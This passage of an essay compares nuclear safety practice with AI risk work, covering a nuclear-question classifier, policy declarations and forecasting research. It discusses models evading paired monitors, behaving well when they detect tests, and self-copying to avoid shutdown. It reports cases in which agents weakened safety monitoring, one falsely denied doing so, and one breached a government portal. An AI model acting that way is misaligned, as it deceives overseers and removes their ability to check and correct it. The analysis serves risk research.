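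*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the reactor engineers' method to AI. It accepts that AI systems are harder to assess, because they adapt to new situations, their workings are hard to see, and their effects on society go far beyond technical failures. It also concedes that the most dependable safety figures for advanced AI would have to come from proofs, but argues that a structured estimate still helps people reason when they are very uncertain. Lewis and colleagues took a similar view of reactors, though they had much better records of component failures.

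Some safety engineers worry that people trust AI systems far too much. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in safety-critical systems, told the magazine eco@work that policymakers disregard the risks because they do not understand how unreliable the systems are. She blames unsubstantiated claims and hype. Her objection is serious for anyone writing a safety case, because a detailed argument could make a general-purpose model look more dependable than it is. An engineer can test a reactor pump under the conditions it will face, but users may give a general-purpose model requests that nobody thought to test.

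*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) offers a partial reply, arguing that a safety case must account for where and how people will use a system, and that general-purpose models need the same careful treatment as narrow ones. A company could therefore justify using a model to summarise maintenance records without claiming that the model could safely run a reactor. But this works only if customers keep to the approved use, so it does not help much with a model that the public can use for almost anything.

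Safety cases can also turn into advocacy, because the company that wants to sell the system often writes them. Rasmussen's team faced a similar problem when deciding how to write about quality control at reactors. A staff member called Gilbert said the team could either look only for evidence that quality control was adequate or report the faults that inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred to report the faults, but the published study left out the planned section. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, accused the team of dishonesty. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge but strongly disapproved of the team for even considering the one-sided approach. One of the reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that part of their report. An AI company could reduce similar suspicion by letting outside reviewers see its unfavourable test results.

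### What if nobody knows the failure rate?

For cases where data are poor, Lewis and colleagues recommended using event trees to map how an accident could happen, and stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to quantify them. AI developers could do this now by listing the steps by which a model might escape control, marking which steps have evidence behind them, and comparing two ways of supervising the same model.

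Developers can also collect some kinds of data much faster than reactor engineers. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Equivalent evidence for a reactor would take 30,000 years of operation, while an AI company might finish the tests in a day. But the result applies only to that version of the model, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

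A model that acts strategically creates a deeper problem. Two independent monitoring programs that each miss 1 percent of harmful actions would both miss 1 in 10,000 harmful actions chosen at random. But a model that could identify the actions both programs miss could take one of those every time, so its chance of evading both would be close to 100 percent. More tests with random actions would not reveal this. The developer would need testers who tried to beat both programs, and even they might miss something that the model could find.

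Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its reactor risk figures, and Lewis and colleagues agreed because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Neither group concluded that sabotage was impossible. Thick walls and backup cooling made it harder, and the NRC introduced stricter security standards without waiting for a probability estimate. A reactor specialist who wants a reliable probability before considering protection against a rogue AI is asking for more than the NRC required for sabotage.

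## What happens when nuclear and AI specialists work together?

Nuclear and AI specialists have cooperated most successfully on a narrow task, building a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions to a chatbot. Larger meetings have produced policy proposals and two public declarations, but fewer testable results. In another case, the Pentagon tried to impose its terms on an AI company, and the talks failed. None of the successful efforts required the specialists to agree about extinction risk, and nobody appears to have measured whether the efforts changed anyone's mind about it.

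### How did two organisations share a test without sharing secrets?

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. Its staff wanted to know whether people could misuse the models to help develop a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading model had been placed in one before.

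Anthropic then needed to know which questions should worry it, but much of what the NNSA knew was classified. The NNSA needed to know whether a filter worked, but Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes this gap between a security agency and a private company as a bigger challenge than the engineering. They got round it in four steps:

1. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see it.
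2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels text automatically, much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. This meant the company did not have to show the NNSA any real conversations.
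4. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The list worked as a boundary object, serving the NNSA as a summary of what weapons specialists look for and Anthropic as a software specification. Anthropic learned what to look for without learning the secrets behind it, and the NNSA learned how well a company could turn the agency's criteria into an automatic check.

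### How good is the filter?

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025. In tests it caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly how many of the prompts were harmless. Every error was a worrying prompt that the filter missed, so if *w* is the share of prompts that were worrying:

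(1 − 0.948) × *w* = 1 − 0.962

*w* ≈ 0.73

That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. By the rule of three, a perfect score on those 80 shows only that the filter probably flags less than 4 percent of similar harmless conversations.

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause trouble when real threats are rare. If people have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and one in 10,000 is worrying, there are 100 worrying conversations, but a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms.

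| Invented case | Worrying | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Conversations the filter flags | 95 | 9,999 |

Only about one flag in 106 would be correct. In real use, Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were trying worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

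At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using the filter on only part of Claude's traffic. The company also said it would share its approach with other AI developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater". According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a filter cannot protect a secret the model does not have. But a model might still save someone time by organising public information, and a filter can alert the company to a user who keeps asking. To judge how much danger the filter removes, outsiders would need to know how much help Claude gives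 without it. Anthropic's announcement does not include that information, and the NNSA may have good reasons to keep it secret.

The filter deals only with misuse. It would not stop a model that had escaped human control, so an AI researcher could help build the filter and remain just as worried about extinction.

The US government wants nuclear institutions and AI companies to do more of this work together, though mainly to speed up science. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes an official push for collaboration between leading AI developers and the national laboratories, which developed the atomic bomb and still support the American arsenal. If that happens, many more weapons scientists will deal with AI researchers in their ordinary work.

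### What did the roundtable exchange?

The Federation of American Scientists held its meeting on AI and nuclear risk in Washington on 10 February 2026, together with the Future of Life Institute. More than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities, companies and foundations attended. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also gave their views.

Nuclear specialists shaped the discussion more than AI researchers did. The organisers asked what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI tools might reduce nuclear risk. Panda and Long, who both work on nuclear policy, wrote the two background papers. Panda's paper mentions superintelligence, but most of the findings concern AI inside nuclear systems.

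The participants exchanged knowledge but did not build anything. Several said AI models are "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a nuclear commander would learn little from a general certificate of reliability. Others objected to the common comparison with the Manhattan Project. The US government built the bomb itself, but private companies are building AI, so the government cannot rely on secrecy or direct control. Spending on AI data centres has also passed $400 billion, according to Federation of American Scientists figures, while the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion.

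The speakers who described a translation problem were talking about communities that "do not yet share language, assumptions, or incentives". Better definitions would help with language but would do little about incentives, because a company that earns more by releasing a model early will still want to do so once it understands nuclear operations perfectly.

The meeting's advice to name the system, its function and the human role is practical. Specialists could ask, for example, whether a model may sort satellite photographs for an analyst who still looks at every one, rather than whether AI belongs in nuclear intelligence. If the analyst will see only the photographs the model selects, the human role and the risk both change, even though the software is the same.

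The Federation also proposed that the two groups communicate regularly through channels such as incident reports, technical briefings and joint red-teaming. The NNSA and Anthropic had already shown that joint red-teaming could work. The roundtable did not reach an overall conclusion about whether AI would make nuclear weapons more or less dangerous.

### Did the funder influence the discussion?

The roundtable was part of a wider series on AI and biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and military operations, which had more than 300 participants in all. The Future of Life Institute funded the series and helped organise it. The institute has taken a public position on AI, publishing an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

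*Converging Risks*, the report that came out of the series, mostly uses two of its three views of AI, the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views, which the Federation of American Scientists says show the global risks most clearly. It pays less attention to the "mirage" view that companies have oversold AI. That is a reasonable choice for a report on global risk, but a nuclear specialist who thinks AI is mostly hype will find less in the report to argue with or build on. The choice does not prove that the funder influenced the report, and the Federation says that the views in its reports are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the funder.

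*Converging Risks* gives officials five questions to ask about any proposal on AI:

- Does the proposal treat people, AI systems or both together as the actor?
- What evidence and past cases does it rely on?
- Which risk or opportunity is it about?
- What evidence would support or challenge it?
- Will that evidence arrive in time to change course?

The questions could work like the standardised forms that collectors filled in for the Berkeley museum. Two people who disagree about superintelligence can both answer them and compare their answers line by line.

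### How did the Nobel laureates' warnings change in a year?

In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and wrote a declaration on preventing nuclear war. A year later, more than 200 people met at the Pope's summer residence near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war together. They included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The table compares the declaration by the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) with the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration.

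| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space given to AI | One paragraph | About as much as nuclear weapons |
| Main concern about AI | Mistakes in nuclear command | A race between countries and companies that also makes nuclear war more likely |
| AI in nuclear command | Human control and more time to decide | No launch decisions by automated systems, and a treaty against "reckless integration" |
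| AI development in general | More dialogue between states | A coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, and developers liable for how their models behave |
| AI that improves itself | Nothing | No fully automated self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt it |

The Chicago declaration described nuclear war as the only "challenge that could end civilization in an afternoon". The Rome Declaration lists "ungoverned AI" among the existential threats. Its demand on self-improvement addresses a central fear of many AI researchers, that AI will design its own successors faster than people can follow. But the declaration does not mention extinction or estimate how likely a loss of control is, so a nuclear specialist who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 and an AI researcher who puts it at one in ten could both sign the document.

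The second meeting had a different subject and many new participants, so its declaration was bound to include more about AI. The change is therefore not evidence that nuclear experts became more worried about AI during the year.

Supporters of the Rome Declaration also emphasise different parts of it. Ruth Mitchell chairs the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), one of the groups behind the meeting. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) reports her argument that nobody can reverse the integration of AI into nuclear systems, so governments must eliminate the weapons. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), nuclear policy fellow Nikita Gryazin disagrees with treating nuclear weapons and AI alike, because governments can reduce and eliminate warheads, whereas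 AI is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations.

The word "reckless" makes it easy to agree on a treaty in principle, but negotiators would have to decide which uses of AI are reckless, and the people who signed in Rome might then discover that they disagree. Gryazin suggests starting with smaller steps, such as warning other countries about exercises that involve autonomous systems and agreeing on how to communicate after an AI incident. He also thinks the Chicago declaration was more specific about human control and decision time.

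On 29 July, two weeks after the Rome meeting, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to control its pace. Clarke calls the request vague. It resembles the laureates' call for a slowdown, but the timing alone does not show that one influenced the other.

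### Who wrote the declarations?

Neither declaration names its drafters. Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) reports that three physicists, Daniel Holz, David Gross and Brian Schmidt, first proposed the Chicago meeting. The organising committee listed by the Nobel Laureate Assembly also included several nuclear specialists, among them Scott Sagan, whose research on near misses supported Perrow's theory of accidents. Nobody on the list is known mainly for work on AI.

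The participants in Chicago negotiated the text over two and a half days. In the University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself*, Holz says it was unclear until the end whether they would agree on anything. Holz thought laureates from outside the field were useful because they were not afraid to tell a nuclear expert "I don't understand what you're saying". By the autumn 129 laureates had signed, though only about 20 had been at the negotiations.

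IPPNW and the Chicago assembly initiated the Rome meeting, and the Vatican hosted it. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since the 1950s, was an organising partner, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Participants discussed the text in working groups. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* describes one group that covered AI regulation, international law and talks between the United States, Russia and China.

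However, the organisers had written at least part of the text beforehand. Clarke quotes a sentence about "an equally dangerous AI race" from their preparatory materials, and the same sentence appears in the declaration. Organisations with a long history of opposing nuclear weapons therefore had a large say in how the Rome Declaration presents AI, although staff from the AI companies were there to discuss it.

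### What happened when the Pentagon tried to set the terms?

Later in February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The contract talks failed.

The Federation of American Scientists, which had held its roundtable before the deadline, called the case a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear weapons. But the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, and a shared glossary would not have saved the contract because each already knew what the other wanted.

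Anthropic had worked well with the NNSA, which is part of the same government as the Pentagon. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, and each had something that the other could not produce alone. The Pentagon, however, was asking Anthropic to give up conditions that the company considered important. Mistrust may have made agreement harder. In 2025 Jones wrote that AI experts reportedly worried that armed forces might misuse the technology, and trusted companies less than international bodies and non-governmental groups.

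Relations were still poor in September, when Emil Michael, one of the Pentagon's negotiators, made his "doom loop" remark. An official who has spent months negotiating against a company may hear its researchers' warnings as part of the negotiation. But the dispute is weak evidence about nuclear specialists, because it was about military AI in general.

### How well do these cases fit the theory?

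Collins, Evans and Gorman sort exchanges by whether people trade willingly and whether they end up with one culture or several. None of the four cases fits their scheme perfectly.

| Case | Closest cell | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for nuclear questions | Cooperative, several cultures | The NNSA controlled the secret knowledge, so Anthropic could not fully check the criteria |
| Roundtable and series | Cooperative, several cultures | Neither group needed a particular result from the other |
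| Nobel laureates' declarations | Cooperative, several cultures | Participants had to agree on a text, though not on what every word meant |
| Pentagon dispute | Coerced, several cultures | Anthropic refused the terms, and the scheme has no place for a trade that fails |

The filter supports the theory's main prediction. Two very different organisations finished a useful project because each needed something specific, without first having to agree on how dangerous AI is. But this is only one case, and organisations tend to announce their successes. If a similar project had stalled because the participants could not agree about extinction risk, outsiders might never have heard of it.

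It is too early to compare the filter with the declarations. A treaty on AI in nuclear command would matter far more than one company's filter, but governments would have to negotiate it. If the Rome Declaration led to such a treaty, a broad meeting would have achieved more than the theory suggests.

### Did working together change anyone's view of extinction risk?

Nobody seems to know what happens. None of these projects published participants' estimates of extinction risk from before and after they worked together. Schmidt, who helped organise the Chicago meeting and signed the declaration in Rome, told Clarke that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". That is one participant's impression, and seeing a risk more clearly could lead someone to think it is larger or smaller than they had thought.

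Organisers could easily find out more by asking everyone for an anonymous estimate on the first and last days. If 60 people changed their estimates and 39 or more moved in the same direction, the shift would be hard to dismiss as luck, because there would be only about a 3 percent chance of it happening if each person were as likely to go up as down. The organisers should also ask people who were invited but could not come, because a frightening news story in the same week might change their estimates too.

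## What evidence would change minds on each side?

A 2023 experiment brought together people who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and people who fear it will, and asked them over two months what would change their minds. The doubters would mostly become more worried if they saw AI systems doing dangerous things, while those who fear extinction would mostly be reassured by progress on alignment. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. The organisers did not recruit nuclear specialists as a group, so the results can only suggest how they would react.

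### The 2023 experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to decide what evidence should change each person's mind, often with a neutral moderator. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the forecasting tournament, and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent.

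Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The median sceptic then spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, the questions they expected to change each group's estimate the most. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. Some cruxes would bring the groups closer together, and others would push them further apart. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

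| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments may not have caused even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because officials and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

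Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other group had given for its own view. This is an easier test than the imitation game, and a few participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The two groups also agreed about a good deal. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group.

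The disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1 percent and the median concerned participant said 32 percent. So a nuclear specialist who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but not extinction would still have a lot to argue about with the concerned group.

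Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable.

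### Which discoveries would have moved them?

The table shows how the median estimates would change if certain things happened by 2030. The sceptics' median started at about 0.1 percent and the concerned group's at 25 percent.

| What might happen by 2030 | Sceptics' new estimate | Concerned group's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown in the real world | 1% | 25% |
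| Top superforecasters are more than 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.75% | 25% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts picked by the concerned group say most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |

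The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics cared about what superforecasters would think in 2030, and concerned participants cared about what alignment researchers would think. If nuclear specialists respond the same way, a respected arms controller who became worried about AI might influence them more than another warning from an AI laboratory.

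Some popular kinds of evidence would have made no difference to the median person in either group, including unusually fast growth in the American economy and a law requiring companies to test models before releasing them. The same was true even of four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems to seek resources and survival whatever their goal. One participant objected that the answer would depend entirely on who judged the demonstrations.

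The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best crux for narrowing the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. The evaluators in the question are METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group.

| | Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | Risk estimate if they do | Risk estimate if they do not |
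|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

If evaluators did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate would rise much further than Blake's. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing and Yael relaxed. Taking 22 percent as a compromise between their forecasts, the gap they should expect in 2030 is:

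0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

So the best question in the project would narrow the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this calculation and estimate a reduction of about 5 percent.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. However, the organisers did not ask how people would react to several surprises together, which could move a sceptic much further than any one of them.

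### What kinds of evidence does each side trust?

The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, because they thought the world seldom follows a theory that closely. The concerned group trusted such arguments more. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, might die out within decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that people could live safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves, since many large animals died out when humans arrived.

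They also counted the steps differently. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for people to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for people to survive. With invented numbers, suppose a sceptic names five things that must all go wrong and gives each a 30 percent chance. The risk of extinction is:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

A concerned participant names five things that must all go right and gives each an 80 percent chance. Now the risk is:

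1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Both calculations treat the steps as independent, but they probably are not. A reactor engineer would recognise the problem from pumps that can fail together because they share a maintenance crew. The two people could make progress by comparing their lists to see whether a step on one is the opposite of a step on the other.

Public arguments about AI show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. It pairs each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looks for the claims on which they first diverge. If people disagreed equally often about every type of claim, the two columns below would match.

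| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of the root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now or was in the past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so safety measures can keep up and well-behaved AI systems can help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. More facts about today's models would help settle their disagreement only if they showed how failures develop or whether people can recover from them.

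Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and few are likely to be nuclear specialists. The guests also left about two in five of their value judgements unspoken, so the language models had to infer them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later comparison between arguments.

### Why not wait for better evidence?

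AI can change faster than researchers can study it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. Governments may adopt rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks.

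The dilemma becomes worse when models can tell that someone is testing them. Suppose evaluators start with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, while a dangerous one passes only 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that a dangerous model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that it passes 95 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance is:

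(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.5%

Failing the test is still strong evidence of danger, but passing it, which used to be very reassuring, now provides almost no reassurance. This also weakens the best crux from 2023, because most of the expected agreement depended on evaluators looking for dangerous abilities and finding none.

If a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, a sceptic can fairly complain that no result would satisfy a worried researcher. The researcher should answer by naming other evidence that would. Evaluators could disguise their tests as ordinary work, compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. If none of these would lower the researcher's estimate of the risk, the complaint is justified.

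### How could each side read the evidence from 2026?

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The designers had strengthened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

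This is good evidence for one step in the argument about extinction, that AI can gain access to computer systems whose owners want to keep it out. A worried AI researcher could reasonably stress how quickly the ability appeared. A sceptic could point out that the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the set-up had given the models extra access at the start. The models were also doing what the evaluators asked, so the result bears more directly on misuse than on loss of control. It doesn't show whether a model could break into a nuclear command system, or would try to without instructions. Repeating the test against active defenders would answer the sceptic's objection about the undefended network.

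OpenAI's published incidents are evidence about what models do without such instructions. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including one in which an agent breached a government data portal in Australia. On 20 October OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, ABC News reported, but the company had no satisfying explanation.

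These cases support the claim that ordinary tasks can lead to unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that makes an AI system harder to supervise. An AI researcher might see an early form of instrumental convergence, because weakening the monitoring helped the agents finish their work. A nuclear specialist might see a familiar combination of a badly designed procedure and an operator who cut corners. Both could be right, but the cases don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or could have stopped people from correcting them. It would also help to know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, since 19 cases in a thousand tasks would mean something very different from 19 in a billion.

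The 2023 forecasts suggest how far such incidents might move people. One question was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Hacking and evading the developer's attempts to limit the system both counted as seeking power. The median sceptic put the chance at 5 percent and the median concerned participant at 30 percent. OpenAI's cases include both kinds of behaviour, although the question also required the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. Even a "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

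Automated AI research matters because it could leave people less time to notice and fix a problem. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of certain research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Staff had given the agents these tasks, which would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that makes models available to users.

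A sceptic could reply that research consists of many tasks in a row. If a project needs five tasks and an agent succeeds at each 46 percent of the time, it completes the whole project only 2 percent of the time:

0.46⁵ ≈ 2%

A worried researcher could answer that agents can try again cheaply. With three independent attempts at each task, and a reliable way to recognise a good result, the chance of completing all five rises to:

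(1 − 0.54³)⁵ ≈ 42%

Their disagreement then depends on how often agents or their supervisors mistake a bad result for a good one, which researchers can measure. OpenAI's figures support the claim that AI is taking over parts of AI research. They do not show whether this will make progress much faster, since experiments also need chips and time, or whether the resulting systems will be harder to control. Nearly all the participants in 2023 agreed that an AI that created and deployed new AI software by itself would be a bad sign. Seeing one would have raised the median concerned participant's estimate to 30 percent and the median sceptic's to 0.21 percent.

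### The five questions applied to one claim

Suppose an AI researcher tells a committee of officials, "AI that automates its own development could escape human control within five years, so governments should be ready to stop it." The table applies the five questions from the Federation of American Scientists to this claim. The answers are invented, and many people in each profession would answer differently.

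| Question | A worried AI researcher | A sceptical nuclear specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the actor? | The AI system | The company that hands it the work |
| What arguments, evidence and past cases does the claim rely on? | OpenAI's incidents, trends in automated research, and animals that died out after humans arrived | Reactor accidents and false alarms, after which people could still repair the system |
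| What kind of risk is it about? | Permanent loss of control | An accident, and also a war if one country tries to stop another's project by force |
| What evidence would support or challenge it? | Models that resist correction more as they improve would support it, and clean results from disguised tests would challenge it | A model that survives a determined attempt to stop it would support it, and exercises in which staff quickly regain control would challenge it |
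| Will the evidence arrive in time, and can anyone speed it up? | Perhaps not, so run the tests now | Probably, but there is no reason to delay the exercises |

The two people still disagree about who the actor is and which past cases matter. But they could both support an exercise in which a company tries to regain control of a model that experts have told to resist. The officials could pay for it without deciding who is right about extinction. A failure by the company's staff would be stronger evidence than a success, because a more capable model might find ways to resist that the experts had not thought of.

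### A joint exercise for nuclear and AI specialists

The exercise below is a proposal and not a description of an existing project. It would recruit 12 nuclear specialists and 12 AI researchers, with worried people and sceptics in both groups so that profession and opinion did not coincide. Evaluators from outside both fields would run it in five steps:

1. Everyone privately estimates the chance of a nuclear war, a lasting loss of control over AI, a catastrophe and extinction, using the same definitions.
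2. Each person explains the case of someone who disagrees with them until that person accepts the explanation, as the procedure for earthquake studies also requires.
3. Each person names observations that would raise or lower their estimates, with a date, a threshold and a judge for each. RAND's four requirements for extinction could supply some of these.
4. Everyone writes down in advance what their new estimate will be if the observation occurs and if it does not.
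5. When the date arrives, the evaluators record what happened, who changed their estimate and how wide the remaining range is.

Writing down both new estimates makes it harder to treat every outcome as confirmation. Suppose a nuclear specialist puts the risk of extinction at 0.5 percent. They give a 10 percent chance that a model will stay out of its developer's control for 30 days in a realistic exercise, and say this would raise their estimate to 3 percent. If *x* is their estimate should the model fail to do so, then:

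0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × *x* = 0.5%

*x* ≈ 0.22%

If the specialist intends to stay at 0.5 percent when the model fails, the numbers are inconsistent and the evaluators can ask why. An AI researcher who planned to become more worried whatever happened would be inconsistent too.

The evaluators should explain the remaining range. They could ask separately about the evidence for and against an outcome, as Lohn recommends, to distinguish a nuclear specialist who has good grounds for expecting people to survive from one who has seen no evidence that they wouldn't.

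Full agreement is an unrealistic goal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. Nuclear and AI specialists might similarly come to agree, for example, that officers usually catch a model's false alarms when they have ten minutes but not when they have two.

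### Secrecy, commercial interests and delay

Nuclear specialists often cannot discuss the weaknesses of real command systems, and AI companies do not publish every test or release every model. Evaluators with access to both could report only whether an agreed threshold had been met, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the secrets behind it. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluators, and sceptics have little reason to change their minds over a result they cannot examine. Some of the observations should therefore come from public models and simulated networks, even if these are less realistic.

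Companies' financial interests and non-profit funders' opinions can both influence the evidence. OpenAI measured its own progress in automating research, and impressive figures may please its investors. The incidents it published were embarrassing, which makes them more believable, but the company still chose which ones to describe. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. In the joint exercise, neither AI companies nor groups that campaign on AI risk should choose the evaluators, and the organisers should publish the questions before anyone knows the answers.

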